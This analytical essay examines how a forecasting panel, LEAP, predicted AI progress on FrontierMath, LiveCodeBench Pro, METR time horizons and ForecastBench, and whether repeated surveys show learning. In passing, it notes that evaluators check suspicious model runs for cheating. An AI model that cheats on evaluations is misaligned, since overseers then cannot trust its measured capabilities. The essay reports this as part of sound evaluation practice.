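The Institute can also adjust or reject a score if a model gained substantially from training on the problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI checked whether this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. With so few problems in the second group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

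Tier 4 scores rose from 13 to 98% in about a year, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring 38% along the way, but they don't count towards this question. LEAP asked about Tier 4 in Wave 3, but only as part of an average. Members forecast the mean score across four tests, which were Tiers 1 to 3, Tier 4, a software engineering test and a test of abstract puzzles. They did this for the best proprietary models and for the best models that anyone can download. FrontierMath has therefore appeared in two waves, but a forecast of the average can't show how anyone's view of one part changed.

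### LiveCodeBench Pro: a test of 15 problems

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones, so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. When it came out in 2025, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. LEAP chose the hard problems because skill at difficult programming may indicate how much AI can contribute to its own development.

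The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and the public weren't much more optimistic about 2026. Todd forecast 23% and describes this as well above average for all three groups. Forecasts for 2030 varied more, and a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. Later sets may be harder, but the Institute has confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median expert's error for 2026 will be at least +19 points, or about +1.1 in log-odds.

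These are large errors on a very small test. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. When the panel answered, four models shared the lead with one correct solution each. Together they had solved three different problems, so their combined score would already have been 20%. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The reader argues that AI's overall ability had therefore improved less than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. This is a fair point, although one model that solves five problems is more useful than four that solve one each.

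With so few problems, luck also affects the score. A model that solves five of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate on such problems between 15% and 58%, but a score of 40.7% on FrontierMath's 290 problems has a margin of error of only about six points either way.

Luck also pushes the answer upwards, because the question is about the best score. If ten models each had a 14% chance of solving each problem, and their successes were independent, the best of them would on average solve 4.3 of the 15, or about 29%. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the effect is smaller. Still, a panel member who correctly judged the ability of a typical leading model and gave that as the forecast would have forecast too low a score.

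The best score may have been higher than 33%, since Todd writes that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Eight of 15 is 53.3%, which fits the small set, but nine of 17 also rounds to 53%, and the set changes every quarter. Oddly, the Institute's post, which came out after the survey, mentions only 33%. The difference could come from a later leaderboard entry dated by the model's release, or from a mix-up with the medium problems, where the best score at launch was 53%. If 53% is right, the median expert's error for 2026 is at least +39 points, or +1.95 in log-odds. The 33% figure is safer, and the forecast was too low even by that figure.

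### Millennium Prize Problems: solved, but not yet for the question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In Wave 2, panel members estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

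| Experts | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter, at most | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Highest quarter, at least | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The other groups' medians were similar. For 2030, experts and superforecasters differed by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Many forecasters who gave high estimates relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Other forecasters in this group argued that AI would speed up the search for patterns and counterexamples, much as computers helped prove the four-color theorem.

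Low forecasters replied that an olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They thought a solution would need new concepts, and current AI could only recombine known techniques. Several noted that models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. One member doubted that the problems were solvable at all, so set 60% as an upper limit.

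OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey. The press reports had named the right problem, and Hassabis's date was off by only about two months, but the solution came from a different company than expected. Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. LEAP's members were not unusually pessimistic. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

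None of this settles LEAP's question, because the answer must come from a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Without one, the answer is no. If AI only assisted, a yes also requires a majority of five specialist mathematicians to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how much Clay's rules affected the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the LEAP paper. The rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, win general acceptance among mathematicians and wait at least two years. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the median.

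Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes solution on the day it came out, the two years would end in September 2028, nine months after the first deadline. The answer for 2027 is therefore likely to be no, which would give the median expert's forecast of 10% an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Someone who had said 90%, correctly expecting AI to solve a problem in time, would score 0.81. However, the question requires only a report from Clay that a solution has been found, not the award of the prize, so an early announcement might be enough for a yes.

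The 2030 answer is uncertain. The solution would have to appear in a qualifying publication by the end of 2028 and then gain acceptance without much delay. Clay took more than seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar wait would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution in late 2033 or later.

The short-range forecasts are poor evidence that members underestimated AI, because a low number could reflect either doubts about AI or a careful reading of the rules, and many low forecasters did mention the two-year wait. The forecast for 2040 is more informative because the wait hardly matters over 15 years. A quarter of experts gave at most a 30% chance that AI would do by 2040 what it did within about a year. Their forecasts may have been reasonable given what they knew, and a single event cannot prove a probability wrong, but their doubts about current AI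 methods were mistaken.

### Why these results cannot show learning

Of these forecasts, only FrontierMath's for the end of 2025 has reached its date. LiveCodeBench Pro's first date is the end of December 2026. FrontierMath's second date and the first for the Millennium problems are at the end of 2027. All three questions also have a date around the end of 2030, and the last Millennium date is in 2040. Early results on the two benchmarks suggest errors in the same direction, but both records jumped within a few weeks of each other around the end of 2025, so a single burst of progress may explain much of both errors.

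An outcome shows the size and direction of a forecasting error, but not whether the same people forecast better next time. In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, the median expert expected FrontierMath to gain 0.65 in log-odds in about half a year. In Wave 4, that winter, the median expert expected LiveCodeBench Pro to gain only 0.82 in about a year, starting from one problem in 15. The panel seems to have become more cautious just as FrontierMath was overtaking its forecast, but the two forecasts are for different benchmarks.

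The comparison proves little, though. The two benchmarks may have different slopes, and the starting point on LiveCodeBench Pro was very uncertain, since one more solved problem would have raised it by 0.77, almost the entire gain the median expert expected. The waves also had somewhat different respondents. To find out whether members learned from FrontierMath, LEAP would need to give the same people the latest FrontierMath score and ask for a new forecast.

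## Length of software tasks and skill at forecasting: the panel's 2026 forecasts and the results

For LEAP's next two benchmark questions, members forecast when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting (Wave 5) and how long a software task AI could reliably complete (Wave 8), rather than the share of problems it would solve. AI has probably advanced faster than most of these forecasts too, but results on both benchmarks have become hard to interpret.

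### What an 80% time horizon is

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

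1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.
2. Each model attempts every task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, then reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

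The curve is the same S-curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = σ(β(ln H − ln t))

Here t is the human time, H is the model's 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance has log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is H × e^(−1.39/β). If β were two-thirds, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The gap is large because models perform unevenly on tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

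A time horizon is not capped at 100%, so it never flattens out the way a percentage score does. Doublings are the natural unit for measuring both progress and forecasting errors.

### Three hours by December, or by May

The longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast, and a further rise of 10% over the nearly eight months left in the year would reach the experts' forecast.

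An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings. About 8.4 months of the year remained when the survey opened, so the median expert's forecast implies a doubling roughly every seven months. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would double 2.1 times and reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

Both rates had some support at the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, close to the experts' rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. The median expert therefore seems to have extended the long-run trend and given little weight to the faster recent one. Todd, who expected the faster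 trend to last, forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

People much closer to the benchmark also forecast too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case growth had sped up. On 5 March, two days after METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, Cotra put the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

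METR published its next large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

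The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, whereas the panel forecast the 80% horizon. There are two rough ways to get from one to the other:

- Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and no model's 80% horizon was above 1.5 hours in April. Its 80% horizon was therefore at most about an eighth of its 50% horizon. An eighth of a 40-hour week is 5 hours.
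- A doubling every 3.6 months, starting from 1.5 hours in April, gives 7.6 hours at the end of December.

By these estimates, the median expert's forecast was 0.6 to 1.2 doublings too low. The first method is very imprecise because the ratio differs between models and the 12-hour figure is uncertain. If the 80% horizon were a twelfth of the 50% horizon, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be almost exactly right.

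### A ruler that is too short

When METR released an enlarged task set in January, it acknowledged that the newest models already failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026), which makes their time horizons hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The 80% horizon should be less affected because it is shorter, and METR has more tasks at shorter lengths. METR also doesn't measure every release. In May it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so the record may have understated what the best models could do.

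Human completion times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

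An error of a factor of 2.3 is about as large as the entire rise the median expert expected in 2026. It matters less than its size suggests, because it would affect both the baseline and the outcome, and the panel was forecasting METR's published number rather than a true horizon. But it could matter if METR changed its measurements partway through the year. The November update did add much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the answer to LEAP's question may depend on which version of the task set counts.

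Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. All of Wave 8's forecasts are for horizons well above 30 minutes, so doublings are a reasonable unit for them.

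A long horizon also means less than many people assume. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. Models do worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The panel's forecasts covered only tasks whose answers a computer can check.

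### Why eight hours in 2030 does not fit 3.4 hours in 2026

Wave 8 also included a question about when AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

These dates imply a sharp slowdown. From 3.4 to 8 hours is only 1.23 doublings. At the pace the median expert expected for 2026, that would take about nine months, which puts eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the milestone comes at the start or the end of the year named:

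| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Eight-hour tasks | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

Even over the whole period from April 2026, the experts' median forecasts imply that task length doubles about every one and a half to two years. This is slower than any rate METR has observed since 2019.

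The median answers to separate questions can seem inconsistent even if no expert contradicted themselves. Suppose there are three experts. The first expects 5 hours at the end of 2026, then a long plateau, with eight-hour tasks only in 2035. The second expects 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the third expects 2 hours and 2030. The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, a combination that none of the three expects. It also implies slower growth after 2026 than two of them expect.

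One person's medians can look inconsistent too. A forecaster might give a 45% chance that the trend continues and eight-hour tasks arrive in 2027. They might spread the other 55% evenly over 2029 to 2040, in case progress stalls. Their median date is then 2030, although 2027 is by far the most likely year. Their forecast for December 2026 could still follow the trend, because a later stall wouldn't affect it.

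The wording "8 hours or more" may also have led some panelists to give later dates, since they could reasonably have read it to include tasks of 20 or 40 hours. A model with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours succeeds less than 80% of the time on tasks that long.

These explanations could account for much of the apparent slowdown in the experts' forecasts and nearly all of it in the superforecasters'. They are less convincing for the public, whose medians imply a doubling time of more than seven years. Finding out how many members really expected progress to slow would require comparing each member's two answers.

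### ForecastBench and its human baseline

Wave 5's benchmark question was about ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI models predict future events. Because the events have not happened yet, the models cannot have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

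The scores run from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI explains that 100% means perfect foresight and 50% is the score for an uninformed guess. The formula is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after an adjustment for how hard the questions were.

That adjustment is essential because humans and AI have answered different questions. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and AI systems have been answering new questions ever since. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the scoring code and showed how the Institute bridges the gap on market questions:

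1. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that have been settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830. The market prices scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173.
2. Over all settled market questions, including the newer ones, market prices scored 0.0769 as of August 2026. Subtracting the superforecasters' advantage gives 0.0596.
3. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so their published score is 75.6%.

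As a side effect, the human score changes even though the human forecasts do not. It fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% by August because the newer questions were harder for the markets. The method also assumes that superforecasters would have beaten the markets of 2026 by as much as they beat those of 2024.

### 2028, 2030 or 2033

The median superforecaster in Wave 5 expected AI to beat this baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment, several superforecasters who gave early dates thought the test favored AI. Many of its questions concern weather, sports or finance, where ready access to data matters more than judgment. One respondent argued that some system would eventually beat the baseline by luck, since new AI forecasts come in every two weeks. Another superforecaster expected the last stretch to be "brutally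 hard" because AI would have to learn when not to be confident.

Most of these dates were later than a simple trend line suggested. In October 2025, four months before the Wave 5 results came out, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated past improvement linearly and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The best model then had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The experts' and the public's medians were later than the end of that interval. Beating a baseline is harder than matching it, which justifies a somewhat later date, but hardly one four years later.

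Progress was slightly faster than the trend line projected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

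For Cassi's overall score, the Institute gives a p-value of 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind are between 0.14 and 0.16. The test did not find a difference in any of these cases, but it could have missed even a meaningful one because the human side had only 57 market questions. The Institute cautions that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that new results could change the ranking, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

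LEAP asked when AI would beat the baseline, so matching it may not resolve the question. If AI beats it by the end of 2027, the median forecast will have been at least three years too late among experts and at least six among the public. The superforecasters, the most optimistic group on this benchmark, will have been off by a year or two.

### Does parity mean anything?

Good Judgment, which had already accused the Institute of summarizing Wave 5 selectively, also disputed the July announcement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared improving AI systems with a human baseline frozen in 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments found that teams do better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters faced many questions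 under severe time pressure, and that AI developers have since been able to study the question types and data sources.

This is a strong objection to the claim that AI now forecasts as well as superforecasters at their best. It matters much less when the result is used to check LEAP's forecasts, because the panel was predicting when AI would beat that same 2024 baseline. Some members explicitly allowed for the baseline's weaknesses and still gave dates that now look late.

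Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. But the humans saw prices too, and at least one wrote that the price looked about right. Dominus calculated that repeating the price shown would score 70.9%. About three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher. Cassi scored 76.6%, so copying the price in the prompt cannot fully explain its result. Copying the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due, would have scored only 72.3%.

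It is less certain that Cassi beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries against the due-date price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly better. Dominus argues that these two can be considered separately because other people had named them beforehand. That argument is weak for Cassi, because the Institute had named it for doing so well on the same leaderboard.

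The Metaculus Cup avoids the frozen baseline because people and AI systems forecast the same events over the same period. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of the best human's 621, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but had written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best humans. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

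The Cup results are limited evidence because they were standings partway through the contest, and a bot can follow every question every day without getting bored. In July, Good Judgment pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had comfortably beaten AI in all of its quarterly competitions. Leading individual humans in an open contest is probably easier than beating a selected group of professionals. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. If that happens, LEAP will have to keep scoring AI against the old baseline as well. Otherwise, its members' forecasts will be judged against a baseline they hadn't seen when they made them.

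## When the same question is asked again

The question LEAP repeated in its eighth wave was about AI's effect on society, so no benchmark score can settle it. Members forecast how important a technology AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts somewhat on average, but many individuals made much larger changes, in both directions.

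### A scale from credit cards to the rise of humans

The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these examples for the top four levels:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | The technology of the century | Electricity |
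| 9 | A technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | A technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Members divide 100% among the levels instead of picking one. For example, a member might give 30% to Level 7, 40% to Level 8, 20% to Level 9 and 10% to Level 10. Their expected level is 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.1, and their most-favored level is 8.

Taken literally, the names mean that each step from Level 7 to Level 9 makes a technology ten times rarer. A rise of 0.2 in the expected level would then mean a technology about 1.6 times as rare (10^0.2). But no instrument can measure a technology's level. Murphy and colleagues give the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of Level 9, but not agriculture. Two people who imagine exactly the same world in 2040 could therefore put it on different levels.

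### A small rise and many large moves

These are the average expected levels for the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, and for the public:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the superforecasters moved to about where the experts had started, which halved the gap between the two groups. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

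In the spring, the average expert gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which makes a 35% chance of Level 9 or above, up from 32% in Wave 1. The superforecasters' distribution was nearly the same, with 34%, 23% and 8.5% on the top three levels.

Forecasters' top choices changed more visibly. Among matched experts, the share who thought Level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice had been Level 7 (38%), but in the spring it was Level 8 (43%). Counting top choices can exaggerate small changes, because someone who goes from 36% on Level 7 and 35% on Level 8 to the reverse has a new favorite but almost the same forecast. Some of the experts who now favor Level 8 may have previously favored Level 9 or 10.

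Individual forecasts often changed a lot. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Those who stayed within one level may still have changed their minds considerably, since one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity.

It isn't clear whether these percentages include the public. If they cover only the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people moved up by more than one level and 29 moved down by more than one, a difference of 11. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to move either way, a difference at least that large would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The large moves alone are therefore weak evidence that opinion shifted upwards.

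Many of these changes may be noise. Dividing 100% among the levels of an abstract scale is awkward, and someone who does it twice, nine months apart, is unlikely to give the same numbers. Suppose nobody's opinion changed, but each answer varied randomly around that opinion with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels. About 24% of people would then move by more than one level, half of them up and half down, which is close to the 26% who actually did. Asking the question again after a week or two, before much had happened in AI, would measure this noise.

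Noise of this kind mostly cancels out in an average. The percentages above are consistent with individual changes having a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. With a little over 200 matched experts, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of 0.20 is probably not just chance. The superforecasters' rise probably isn't either, but there are at most 60 of them, so their average is about half as precise, and there is not enough data to show that they moved more than the experts did.

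The average rise suggests that events since the summer of 2025 made AI seem more important than panel members had expected. The end date stayed at 2040, so the passage of time alone gave them no reason to raise their forecasts. Benchmark scores may have influenced them, but they may have been more impressed by how many people use AI or how much companies spend on it. Answering surveys about AI for nine months could also have made the subject seem more important.

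Asking the question again also cannot show whether members became more accurate. Nobody will know for many years how much impact AI has had by 2040, and even then it will be a matter of judgment. A member could forecast near-perfect benchmark scores and still choose Level 7 if they think institutions will be slow to use what the models can do.

### How dropouts can look like changes of mind

The matched averages leave out everyone who quit after Wave 1, and this matters because dropouts can produce a shift of the size LEAP found. Imagine a panel of 300 experts in which 150 skeptics expect Level 7.4 and 150 enthusiasts expect Level 8.3. The average is 7.85. Nine months later 90 of them have quit, and the other 210 give exactly the same answers as before:

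| Who quits | Skeptics remaining | Enthusiasts remaining | New average | Apparent change | Change among matched respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 skeptics, 45 enthusiasts | 105 | 105 | 7.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 skeptics, 30 enthusiasts | 90 | 120 | 7.91 | +0.06 | 0 |
| 90 skeptics | 60 | 150 | 8.04 | +0.19 | 0 |

In the last row, the panel's average rises by almost as much as the LEAP experts' did, although nobody has changed their forecast. Attrition alone produces a rise this large only if skeptics quit far more often than other panelists. If they are twice as likely to quit, the average rises by only 0.06.

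Matching removes this illusion, but it can't show what the people who quit would have said. Suppose instead that the 210 who stay raise their forecasts by 0.20 on average. If the 90 who quit would have kept theirs the same, the rise for the original 300 is only 0.14. The rise would be zero only if those 90 would have lowered their forecasts by 0.47 on average, nearly half a level. Attrition may well have inflated LEAP's result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

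### No repeated benchmark question through Wave 10

The Forecasting Research Institute mentions no repeated benchmark question in its posts on Waves 9 and 10. It could have repeated one without saying so, but its first repeat was the lead finding of its Wave 8 post, so it would probably have announced another.

Both waves used the slow and rapid progress scenarios only as conditions for other forecasts. For 2030, the median expert in Wave 9 put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In Wave 10, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. A member who came to think rapid progress much more likely would have no reason to change these four numbers, so repeating such questions would not show how fast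 members expect AI to improve.

LEAP came closer to repeating a question about progress itself in February 2026, when it asked again about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The wording of the original question, from Wave 1, later caused a dispute. In that wave, the average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose the slow scenario and 23% to choose the rapid one. In February, the median among 231 experts was 24% for slow, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid.

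These numbers aren't comparable enough to show that forecasts were stable, although they look it. The summer figures are averages and the February figures are medians, which tend to be lower when a few people give a scenario a very high chance. The February answers also appear to be probabilities, not forecasts of a vote. Wave 8 then used a third version of the question, about when the rapid scenario would arrive. Without the same wording and matched respondents, we can't tell whether members now expect faster progress than they did in 2025.

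### A separate sample gave rapid progress half the chance

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a separate sample of economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists, on average, gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

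The full paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is mainly about how AI progress would affect the economy. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. If AI progress is rapid, experts expected growth of around 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

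LEAP's February wave included a shortened version of this survey, so two different samples answered the same questions within a few months of each other. These are the median probabilities:

| Group | Slow, separate sample | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, separate sample | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| All experts | 30% | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
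| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario twice the chance that experts in the separate sample did. The *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* paper offers two possible reasons. One is that economists were 57% of the experts in the separate sample but only 23% of LEAP's. This can't be the main reason, because the forecasts of the economists in the two samples differ by as much as those of the experts as a whole.

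The other difference is timing. LEAP's survey ran from 9 February to 2 March, but some people in the other sample had answered as early as October. If experts became more impressed with AI over the winter, LEAP's later answers would be higher.

Two further explanations seem at least as plausible. People who agree to a year of monthly surveys about AI may already expect more from it than colleagues who agree to a single one. LEAP's members had also been answering such surveys since the summer, and part of the difference could be panel conditioning, where taking repeated surveys changes people's answers. Self-selection should matter less for the superforecasters, because both samples drew on the same small community, but the two groups still differed by 14.5 percentage points on the slow scenario. Some of that gap may be chance, since one sample had only 38 superforecasters and the other 55.

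The public's answers barely differed between the samples. This counts against any cause that should have affected everyone equally, such as a difference in how the two surveys presented the scenarios. It doesn't rule out timing, since the public's answers also changed least when LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact.

These two surveys show how badly a repeated cross-section can mislead. Someone who treated the separate sample as the first round and LEAP's February wave as the second would conclude that within a few months experts had doubled the probability they gave to rapid progress, though none of them may have changed their mind.

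The samples agreed much more closely about the effects of rapid progress. Economists' median forecast for US growth in 2030 under the rapid scenario was 3.3% a year in the separate sample and 3% in LEAP. When no scenario was specified, both medians were 2.5%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress should raise a growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points, which helps explain the match. A panel can therefore change its view of AI progress considerably without changing its economic forecasts much.

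### Older surveys of AI researchers

In its repeated cross-section of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked some respondents when there would be an even chance that machines could do every occupation. The combined answers were:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
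|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Some of that jump could come from who answered, because the 2023 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals and the earlier surveys from only two. But different people answered the two earlier surveys and gave almost identical dates, so the jump is probably a real change of opinion in the field.

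The dates themselves deserve much less trust. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet in 2023 the date researchers forecast for every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Between 2016 and 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions. Researchers' answers evidently depend heavily on how a question describes the milestone, so a trend is meaningful only if the wording stays the same.

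*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that included some of the researchers who had answered in 2016. The returning researchers' combined date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, close to the 2016 result.

A repeated cross-section would thus have shown no change, while the panel showed a delay of 14 years. However, the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant. These researchers did not expect human-level AI sooner, even though their forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier.

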